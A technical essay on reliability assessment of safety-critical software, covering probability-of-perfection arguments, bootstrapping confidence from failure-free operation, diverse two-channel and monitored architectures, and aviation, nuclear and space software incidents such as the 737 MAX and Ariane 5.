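In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) studied this problem for systems simple enough that they might be perfect. Their assessor states a prior Pp and some partial beliefs about the likely values of the pfd if the software is imperfect. They ruled out sets of priors that seemed generally unreasonable, so that the result would be no more conservative than necessary. They judged the resulting probabilities potentially useful, but did not claim that the numbers in their examples were realistic.

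A partial belief about an imperfect program's pfd helps. Suppose Pp is 0.9, and the assessor believes an imperfect program would have an 80% chance of a pfd of at least 10⁻⁴. Then 50,000 demands without failure would nearly rule out a pfd that high and raise Pp to at least 0.978. Further testing can't guarantee more than that, because the other 20% covers programs whose faults might be too rare to find. This limit depends on the assessor's belief about rare faults, which is hard to check.

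An older approach removed the ceiling by assuming that no fault could be too rare. In the 1990s, the software researcher Jeffrey Voas and colleagues proposed measuring a program's "testability", the probability that it would fail a test if it contained a fault. If an assessor knows that this probability is at least *h*, then after *n* successful tests

Pp after the tests ≥ Pp / (Pp + (1 − Pp) × (1 − *h*)ⁿ)

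Ten thousand successful tests raise a Pp of 0.5 to 0.99995 if *h* is 1 in 1,000. Testers can choose whatever tests expose faults best, even if they don't imitate real use, provided *h* refers to those tests.

But this increase depends almost entirely on the assumption that an imperfect program has a pfd of at least *h*. If the program's fault would cause a failure only once in a million tests, the same ten thousand successes should raise Pp from 0.5 to barely 0.503. The assessor cannot discover the mistake from more successful tests, because if the prior gives zero probability to pfds between 0 and *h*, their probability will remain zero whatever the evidence.

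Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, replaced the single figure for testability with a distribution over possible pfds. In their examples, each tenfold range of pfd was equally likely, down to some lower limit. They thought this was closer to how people usually reason about software than the uniform distribution. After a million successful tests, a program with an initial Pp of 0.1 and a lower limit of 10⁻⁶ had a Pp of about 0.87, compared with about 0.64 for a program with an initial Pp of 0.5 and a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁴. The lower limit, a guess about the rarest possible fault, affected the result more than the fivefold difference in initial Pp.

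They also showed that high testability is not always desirable. A programmer could achieve it by structuring a program so that any fault causes frequent failures. This makes a successful test more informative, but it also makes the program more dangerous if a fault remains. They concluded that testability arguments could not yet support the acceptance of critical software, because nobody had a trustworthy way to measure testability. In 2013, Strigini and Povyakalo dropped the assumption, arguing that experiments can hardly show that something very unlikely, and never observed, is impossible. As a result, their method predicts survival but does not guarantee that Pp itself has risen.

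### Extending confidence in stages

Rushby and colleagues estimated that an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support much confidence about its whole lifetime. They argued that certifiers at first need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. In a process called bootstrapping, if those months pass without failure, the experience supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet, and so on.

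With a probability of perfection (Pp) of 0.95, 1,000 failure-free test flights give at least a 0.964 probability that the next 10,000 flights will also be failure-free. If each aircraft makes 300 flights a year, about 67 aircraft would make 10,000 flights in the first six months.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example in hours. A system may need assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but only 10⁵ in its first year. Under the 10*n* rule, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for this first stage. If the first stage has no failures, testing and operation total 1.1 × 10⁵ hours, which supports a second stage of 1.1 × 10⁶. Each successful stage multiplies the total by eleven, so it exceeds 10⁹ hours after five stages.

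The worst-case chance of failure is 3.6% in every stage, but these risks do not add up to about 17% over all five. Each stage's worst case assumes a different pfd, and a program has only one. Before the first stage, the chance of surviving all five is at least 0.95, and in the worst case it is not much higher, so dividing the lifetime into stages doesn't make the initial reliance on perfection any safer. Stages do let the regulator approve a limited amount of new operation at each decision, and stop if something goes wrong.

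Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out the mathematics of such a policy. They define a "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. The horizon is *k* times the length of past operation, where *k* depends on Pp and on the confidence required. For 95% confidence, the assessor needs a Pp of only 0.5 if the future period is one-fifth as long as the past, 0.82 if it is equally long, 0.93 if it is ten times as long, and nearly 0.95 if it is a hundred times as long. Bishop and colleagues state that confidence about a future much longer than the past must come mostly from the prior.

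A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster than the calendar suggests. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. For the total to become *k* + 1 times as large, the elapsed time has to grow by a factor of √(*k* + 1). After *t* years without a mishap, the horizon in calendar time is therefore

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

One year of safe operation covers about the next 2.3 years when *k* is 10, and about 1.45 years when *k* is 5. If the manufacturer doubles production after five years, the horizon for a *k* of 5 drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

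"Probability of Perfection" gives the example of five automated vehicles that complete a two-year trial, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With a Pp of 0.92, the operator can have 95% confidence that another 600 vehicle-months will be free of mishaps, which is ten years of operation for the same five vehicles. But if ten more vehicles enter service each month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the confidence always extends at least about 15 months ahead. A regulator could use such calculations to limit how fast a fleet may grow.

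Bishop and colleagues' argument requires that the system and its use stay the same, that past demands be representative of future ones, that no mishap has occurred, and that failures on different demands be close to independent. They thought a high probability of perfection plausible mainly for simple systems, such as a safety monitor on a vehicle that does a limited task in a mine or factory.

For more complex systems, they suggest "effective fault-freeness", confidence that the pfd is below some very small value rather than exactly zero. This gives nearly the same results as long as that value, multiplied by the number of future demands, is much less than the acceptable risk. Beyond that point, the worst case treats the small value as the true pfd. An assessor who claimed only that the pfd was below 10⁻³ would still be predicting failures at that rate after a billion failure-free demands.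 To make useful predictions over more demands, the assessor would have to establish a stricter bound by other means, such as more verification.

### Who bears the early risk

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that bootstrapping exposes road users to undue risk while the evidence accumulates, whether it relies on test mileage alone or on a claim that the system is "probably perfect". Koopman raised the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman concluded that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case instead of on the testing.

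Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping as sound when it starts from justified prior confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the talk's criticism of "probably perfect" arguments, unless Koopman's complaint is that developers rarely have that justification. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users bear more risk, but argue that this is ethical because the estimated risk is low enough at every stage. They appeal to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this view, the assessor first shows that the risk is tolerable and then uses successful operation to reduce the estimate further.

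In the paper's example, the worst-case chance of failure in the next hour is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ after the 10⁴ hours of testing and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ by the end of the first stage, so it is about eleven times higher for the earliest users than for those at the end of that stage. The first figure is almost two thousand times the 10⁻⁹ that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. Bringing the worst case down to 10⁻⁹ would take about 19 million hours without failure.

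These are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. Still, the reply is incomplete, because a 3.6% chance of failure in a stage measures risk to the whole programme. A regulator who cares about fairness to the first passengers also needs a limit on the risk per hour or per flight. The example could meet the limit on programme risk in every stage and still exceed the hourly or per-flight limit in the early ones. Longer testing before release, a higher Pp or a credible backup claim would reduce the early risk, and the regulator can calculate how much of each is needed.

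Bishop and colleagues describe their goal as more modest than certifying a system for life, and I think they are right. Bootstrapping is a defensible way to control the growth of a fleet that is already safe enough to begin service. Whether the fleet is safe enough to begin depends on earlier scrutiny and testing.

### What breaks the inference

A single failure of the relevant kind invalidates the argument, because perfect software can't fail. Pp falls to zero, and the assessor, who never committed to any view about positive pfds, has no useful bound on the probability of the next failure. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because when a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, its operators normally withdraw it, find and fix the fault, or show that the failure had another cause.

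Losing all confidence after a failure is less sensible where society tolerates occasional failures. If the requirement is a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁸, a system that exactly meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing within its first ten million demands, and an even chance within seventy million, so one failure doesn't show that the system is unacceptable. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend their method for systems that should never fail in their lifetime, or for the early life of other systems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a separate model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, under plausible assumptions, even if some repairs are imperfect. That result supports continued operation after a failure.

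Software updates undermine confidence even when no failure has occurred. An updated program has no operating history, and a one-line change can introduce a fault that causes failure on the first demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, an assessor can still count the old version's record if there is convincing evidence that the new version is at least as safe. The old record would then, at worst, understate the new version's safety. In practice, the assessor will not be certain that the new version is at least as safe, and this doubt limits how much the old record can contribute.

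*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows the size of that limit with an example of a vehicle that moves to a new operating context. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle's reliability and 90% confidence that the new context is no worse than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, confidence is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises this lower bound to about 89.9%, but further scenarios from the old context add less and less, and the initial beliefs limit how high it can go.

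If the scrutiny did not cover the new conditions, the assessor has to reconsider Pp as well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, stress that any assessment made before operation may be wrong, and cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of badly wrong assessments.

The record may also be unreliable. If engineers notice only half of the failures, *n* demands with no reported failure provide only about as much evidence as *n*/2 demands on which every failure would be noticed. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. When a safety monitor makes a vehicle brake and nothing bad happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that include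 the number of a monitor's failures but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. They found that assessors who try to use such records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Finally, an assessor may count the same tests twice. Suppose Pp is 0.8 from reviews and analysis, and a fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 demands. A run of 1,000 demands without failure properly raises Pp to 0.92. If the assessor then treats 0.92 as the prior and updates on the same run again, Pp rises to 0.97, and the doubt falls from 8% to 3% without any new evidence.

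An assessor can easily count the same test evidence twice by accident. Testing is one of the barriers in Bloomfield and Guerra's fault-removal model, so a probability of perfection (Pp) derived from that model may already reflect the tests. A certifier who is asked for a Pp after the flight tests will also find it hard to ignore that they went well. The simplest precaution is for the assessor to write down Pp and the evidence behind it before seeing the results of the run that will update it.

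## Combining a fallible system with a possibly perfect backup

Some plants divide the work between a complex system that engineers test and a simple backup that they try to show is perfect, rather than relying on both testing and scrutiny of a single program. Sizewell B, the British nuclear power station, has such a pair. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this much code had no faults, so the system only needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement and each system a channel.

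Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, gives the required pfd for the whole arrangement as 10⁻⁷ and reconstructs how the safety case seems to have reached it. Engineers could justify 10⁻³ for the primary system. The secondary system was so simple that 10⁻⁴ looked very pessimistic, and multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁷. Everyone knew that the two systems might not fail independently, but they expected the pessimism about the secondary system to make up for any dependence.

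Littlewood objected that this replaces one quantity with a quite different one. Whether the pessimism is sufficient depends on how strongly the failures are linked, and nobody had measured that. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo later tried to make this informal reasoning more rigorous, using the assessor's probability that the pair is no worse than two independent channels would be.

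### Why multiplying two failure probabilities is wrong

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A model by Eckhardt and Lee had already suggested that this happens because some demands are harder than others. If one version fails, the demand was probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail too.

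Suppose that one demand in a hundred is hard, and that each channel has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each channel's pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. The chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplication would give. The general formula is

system pfd = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that the two channels fail on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example, the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ and makes up nearly the whole result.

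The second channel is still worth having, since it made the system ten times safer. But an assessor can't tell how much safer without the covariance, and estimating that seems as hard as measuring the whole system's pfd directly.

### What perfection changes

Littlewood's proposal was to stop asking how often the simple channel fails and ask how likely it is to be imperfect. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system survives the demand if A works, and it also survives if B is perfect. It can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect, so

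P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails, B imperfect) × P(A fails, B imperfect)

The first factor is unknown. Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, which means assuming that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. This is very pessimistic, since a backup with one obscure fault would normally still rescue A most of the time. What remains is

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B

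The last step makes multiplication valid. Whether B contains a dangerous fault is settled before the demand arrives, so if *p*_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing a demand from one urn and a program for B from another, where the colour of one ball doesn't affect the colour of the other.

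A fault in B may well affect the same hard demands that cause A to fail, but this no longer matters because the calculation already assumes the worst possible overlap. In 2000 Littlewood only assumed that A's failure is independent of B's imperfection, arguing that this was more believable than independence between two sets of failures. The 2012 paper derived this independence, on the condition that both probabilities are known.

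The argument needs B to be perfect. Having a valid proof is also a fixed fact about B, but it doesn't guarantee that B will handle this demand, because the proof may start from a mistaken specification. The quality of the proof is evidence about *p*_B. Rushby's budget of roughly 10⁻⁴ for the ways a proof can mislead was meant for a channel of this kind.

For Sizewell B, 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ again gives 10⁻⁷, but the 10⁻⁴ is now the probability that the secondary system's design contains any dangerous fault, instead of the probability that the system fails on a demand (its pfd). This is a stronger claim because a channel's average pfd can't exceed its probability of imperfection. Assessors who use the new argument therefore need better evidence about the backup, but they no longer need to know how the two channels' failures overlap.

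The same reasoning applies to a whole service life. A reactor protection system that faces 60 demands, with a primary pfd of 10⁻³, has about a 5.8% chance of at least one primary failure. If the backup has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect, the chance that the pair ever fails is at most 0.058 × 10⁻⁴, or about 6 in a million. That chance can't exceed 10⁻⁴ however many demands arrive.

### When one doubt affects both channels

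In practice an assessor has only beliefs about *p*_A and *p*_B, and these beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the reactor, and so become less confident in B as well.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the problem. If they did, *p*_A is 10⁻⁴ and *p*_B is 10⁻³. If they didn't, *p*_A is 10⁻² and *p*_B is 10⁻¹. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the bound requires the average of the products, which is about 10⁻⁴, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of more than eight.

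Littlewood and Rushby argue that only something common to both channels can properly link the beliefs, such as a shared sensor or a misreading of the safety requirements. They collect all such doubts in a single probability, *C*, and assume that if a common fault exists, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

system pfd ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

where *p*_A and *p*_B are now the assessor's average values when there is no common fault. Since *C* is small, *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B is close enough.

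| *C* | *p*_A | *p*_B | Bound on system pfd | Share due to *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9% |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. The second comes from *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter that explains the method to assessors. Moving from the second row to the third requires ten times better evidence about each channel but lowers the bound by only 9%.

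The chapter presents its result as high confidence in the whole system, built from lower confidence in each channel. But ten elevenths of the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is the value of *C*, which the chapter took from a regulatory limit and not from evidence about any system. (It also quotes that limit per operating hour, although the formula needs a probability per demand.)

### Claim limits

The limit is customary in Britain, where assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good the evidence looks. For civil nuclear plants, the recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby read such limits as an admission that some doubt will always remain about top-level matters, such as whether the safety requirements are right.

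They thought 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible value for common-cause failure alone, because the channels share so little and their common requirements are those the whole safety case depends on. But they recommended 10⁻⁵ so that *C* would also cover any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs.

Even 10⁻⁵ is hard to justify. Taken literally, it means the assessor sees only one chance in 100,000 that the shared requirements contain a dangerous mistake, yet most dangerous faults in certified aircraft software have come from requirements. An assessor who puts that chance at 1% can still reach 10⁻⁵ for a single demand by arguing that such a mistake would affect only one demand in a thousand. That argument needs its own evidence, perhaps from realistic testing of both channels, and the risk then grows with use, to about 6 in 10,000 over 60 demands.

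With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the method can't justify Sizewell B's 10⁻⁷, the figure that prompted it, because *C* alone is a hundred times larger. *C* is also 10,000 times larger than the pfd of 10⁻⁹ that Zhao and colleagues cite as claimed for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK European Pressurised Reactor. Littlewood and Rushby suggested two interpretations. Perhaps people should distrust claims of such extreme reliability, especially when they depend on very small common-cause probabilities, or *C* may be too crude because it combines real common faults with a mere lack of independence in someone's beliefs.

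Both seem right. *C* is crude, but a better way of handling linked beliefs wouldn't tell anyone whether the requirements are correct.

### Doing without C

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) looks for bounds that hold however the two beliefs are linked. One of its rules is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

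This sounds far better than 10⁻⁵, but the pfd could be anything in the remaining 15%. To get a single probability of failure, the assessor has to average over that doubt too. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider someone who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻². In the worst case, both 5% doubts come true together, with A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The system's pfd is then about 0.05, which is too high to operate a reactor.

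The bound falls steeply if the assessor can rule out extreme values of *p*_A and *p*_B. If the assessor is certain that *p*_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and *p*_B no worse than 10⁻¹, the worst case is roughly 0.05 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper gives 10⁻⁵ because of an error in one term.) Almost all of the improvement comes from the two upper limits, so a regulator should question those first.

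Another of their results gives some support to engineers who multiply deliberately pessimistic numbers. If the assessor raises the average value of *p*_A by one standard deviation, does the same for *p*_B, and multiplies the two, the product is a safe bound however the two are linked. For the assessor who was 90% sure that the engineers understood the problem, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, above the correct 10⁻⁴. The result does not justify the original Sizewell B argument, which multiplied two pfds, because failures of the channels would still be linked even if both pfds were known exactly.

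### Backups and monitors that act when they shouldn't

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate kind of failure with its own probability of imperfection. A missed shutdown can happen only when the reactor needs one, perhaps twice a year, whereas a false shutdown can happen at any moment. The rate of false shutdowns due to B is at most

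(rate of false shutdowns if B is imperfect in this respect) × (probability that it is)

Designers have to weigh this new harm against the missed shutdowns that B prevents. For a reactor, the harm may be mostly lost electricity, but on an aircraft, shutting down the wrong thing can kill people.

Aircraft rarely have a safe state to fall back on in flight, so their designers use a variant called a monitored architecture. One channel does all the work, while a simpler monitor watches it and raises an alarm if it violates a safety property. Other systems then ignore the faulty channel and take over its job. The same arrangement can guard a component that contains machine learning. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

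*M* + *f*_A × *p*_B

where *f*_A is the working channel's failure rate, *p*_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures, and *M* is the rate of failures due to anything they share, such as a sensor.

Industry guidance for aircraft already suggests a similar arrangement, in which a function needing Level A assurance can consist of a Level C working channel and a Level A monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that their formula could justify such rules. If the Level C channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate usually tolerated for a "major" failure, the monitor needs a *p*_B of 10⁻⁴ for the product to be 10⁻⁹, which leaves nothing for *M*. A Level A monitor may or may not be that good, since nobody has measured the probability of perfection that Level A provides.

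In a 2006 position paper, certification authorities from Europe and the Americas worried about relying on development assurance alone for complex flight-critical functions, and suggested diverse or simple designs as a further protection. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as another kind of claim limit, on how much any complex single channel can be trusted.

False alarms can require even stronger evidence than missed alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if false alarms have serious consequences and nothing is known about how often an imperfect monitor would raise them, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Realistic tests without a false alarm could show that even an imperfect monitor would raise them at a rate of no more than about 10⁻³, and a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ would then be enough.

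Two incidents show what these numbers don't measure. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It was sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept them from reaching the data bus. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer was designed to disregard it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

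Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to take the monitored property from the safety case rather than from the software's detailed requirements. A monitor that checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

In the other incident, in May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor's designers had considered that rate physically implausible, so the monitor, working as specified, treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data bus. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a time.

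A high probability of perfection, judged against that specification, would not have helped. A warning sign matches the danger better in some situations than in others, so Littlewood and Rushby say it needs its own reliability figure. They doubted that a good enough sign existed for Flight 903 and concluded that the aircraft needed a different design.

### A backup that may fail extremely rarely

In the worst case, a failure-free run does nothing to make exact perfection more credible, and even under milder assumptions the gain soon levels off. Zhao and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than some very small number ε, much like the effective fault-freeness that Bishop and colleagues later suggested for complex systems. If *p*_B now stands for the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, then

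system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The second term is unchanged. The first accounts for the occasional failures of a quasi-perfect B, assuming that A fails on all of those occasions too. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's.

One way to choose ε is to find a value that is as good as perfect over the system's lifetime. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in 50 years, a 99% chance of no failure requires an ε of about 10⁻⁴. But if *p*_A and *p*_B are both 10⁻³, this ε raises the bound for a single demand to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times what it would be with exact perfection. To support a system pfd of 10⁻⁷, ε would also have to be below 10⁻⁷.

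The benefit is that *p*_B can keep falling as tests succeed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor begins with 95% confidence that at least 90% of programs from B's development process are perfect. The assessor is also 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴. The table shows the resulting bounds on the system's pfd, each with at least 85% confidence.

| Failure-free demands on B | Bound using perfection | Bound using quasi-perfection |
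|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Quasi-perfection gives the worse bound until the number of tests exceeds roughly 1/ε, here a million. That many tests would be strong evidence alone. By the usual calculation, ten million failure-free demands give 99% confidence that B's pfd is below about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the pair can't fail more often than B does. That calculation makes stronger assumptions about the assessor's starting beliefs. Still, on these figures, quasi-perfection helps most where ordinary testing of the backup would nearly be enough. Zhao and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrative. Both bounds are safe, so an assessor can calculate both and use the lower.

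### Scrutiny of the result

The most searching criticism comes from a colleague at the same research centre in London. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, considered an assessor who adopts Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions and then learns from the record of each channel separately. The assumptions remain conservative while neither channel fails. But if A fails once and B handles the demand correctly, the assessor concludes that B must be perfect, because under the pessimistic assumption an imperfect B would have failed too. The assessor then becomes certain that the system will never fail. In Popov's example, a single failure of A in 5,000 tests removes a 50% doubt about B.

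Popov calls the model brittle and doubts that it is suitable for practical assessment. The objection is decisive against using the assumption in this way, but it leaves the original bound intact. Assuming that an imperfect B always fails when A does is safe for predicting the next failure, because it can only overstate the risk. The assumption is unsafe when the assessor is using B's successes to learn about it. If an imperfect backup would miss half the demands that defeat A, one rescue should raise the probability that B is perfect from 0.5 to only 0.67.

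Popov also showed that an assessor who records only whether the whole system worked can miss a failure of B. If B fails on a demand that A handles correctly, the system still works and the assessor records a success. But B is now known to be imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound on the system's pfd is no better than A's own pfd. Operators who rely on this argument need to log each channel's response to every demand.

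The book chapter for assessors is more favourable and describes the necessary evidence as practical to obtain, but it explains the method without testing it on a real system. No regulator or licensee appears to have published a safety case that uses the result, though British Energy, then the operator of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, was among the funders of Littlewood's work on the 2012 paper. The paper states that the funders don't necessarily share its views. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues knew of no real system with two diverse channels whose evaluation was convincingly conservative at every step. Evaluators usually claimed a pfd for each channel and dealt with the dependence between them informally, and some assumed independence.

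A reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that this would change. Assessors who won't state a full probability distribution because they may face legal consequences if they are wrong may be just as unwilling to state two or three points on it. Zhao and colleagues replied that any usable claim requires at least these few numbers, and that an assessor who can't supply them should not make the claim.

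## Evidence from the service record of certified systems

An assessor who doesn't know how to estimate the probability of a hidden fault can look at how often software that passed intensive scrutiny later proved dangerous. Nobody has a full count, but investigators have explained the best-known cases in detail.

### Faults in the code

Twenty minutes before the Space Shuttle's first planned launch, on 10 April 1981, the backup flight computer failed to synchronise with the four main ones. An earlier change to a delay in the start-up code had left about a 1 in 67 chance, each time the computers were switched on, that the main ones would start with their timing slightly wrong. The Shuttle flew two days later. The fault means the software was not perfect with respect to having a working backup at every launch, but it could still have been perfect with respect to avoiding loss of the vehicle,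 since the fault did no harm on the ground.

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur pitched up by itself, climbed about 3,000 feet and slowed until the stall warning went off. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had six accelerometers. One had failed in 2001, and the software had rightly stopped using it. When a second one failed, a software error let the unit use the first again, and the autopilot responded to accelerations that weren't happening. The pilots took over and landed safely. Australian investigators found that testing and certification had not revealed the error, and the FAA ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the software. A claim that the software was perfect would have been false, because perfection would have ruled out this fault.

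Another coding fault came to light in 2015, this time in a laboratory. It was a real example of the counter overflow that Daniels and Tudor use as a hypothetical in their argument. Each generator on a Boeing 787 has a control unit with a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. If all the units had started together, they would shut down together and cut off the aircraft's AC power. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals until Boeing had new software.

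Rushby said in a 2013 talk that every aircraft incident due to software had its root cause in flawed requirements rather than implementation. Most of the serious cases do come from requirements, but the 777 incident fits his claim only if its error counts as a mistake in the software's detailed requirements, and the 787's counter problem is even harder to describe that way.

### Faults in requirements and assumptions

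In October 2008, an Airbus A330 over Western Australia twice pitched nose-down without a command, injuring at least 119 people. One of its three air-data units had begun to send occasional false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers responded to a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike arrived just as that time ran out, they accepted it as genuine. This was what their designers had specified. Investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so any feasible amount of realistic testing was unlikely to reveal the flaw, though a reviewer who asked what happens after 1.2 seconds might have found it in an afternoon.

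Rushby calls the software in the A340 fuel emergency "correct but imperfect", since the suppressed warning and the choice of the wrong computer both followed from the design. Daniels and Tudor describe two similar accidents involving Airbus A320s. At Warsaw in 1993, the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because a requirement prevented them from deploying until both main landing gear struts registered weight. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, because the other engine's reverser was out of order. A requirement prevented either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. Each requirement contributed to the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

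The worst case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Daniels and Tudor note that the software implemented its requirements correctly. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the crashes to failures in requirements engineering, safety culture and independent verification, and adds that Boeing's own analyses underestimated the risk. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Boeing had also come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, so certification did not necessarily mean outside scrutiny.

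All of these programs were imperfect because their requirements were flawed. A proof that the MCAS code met its requirements would have succeeded, but it would not have prevented the crashes.

The first Ariane 5 flight failed in June 1996 because its guidance software relied on an assumption about the rocket that had been true of Ariane 4. The software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a velocity-related value into a 16-bit number. The value could not grow too large to fit on Ariane 4, but it did on Ariane 5's faster trajectory. The backup guidance unit and then the main one, which ran the same program, shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The code may therefore have been perfect for Ariane 4 even though it was certain to fail on Ariane 5.

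Software failures can also be hard to separate from hardware failures. In October 2025, an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command. *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (Clyde & Co, 2025) reports 15 injuries. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and about 6,000 aircraft needed urgent fixes. EASA (2026), the European regulator, describes the worst case in its airworthiness directive as an elevator movement that exceeds what the aircraft's structure can withstand.

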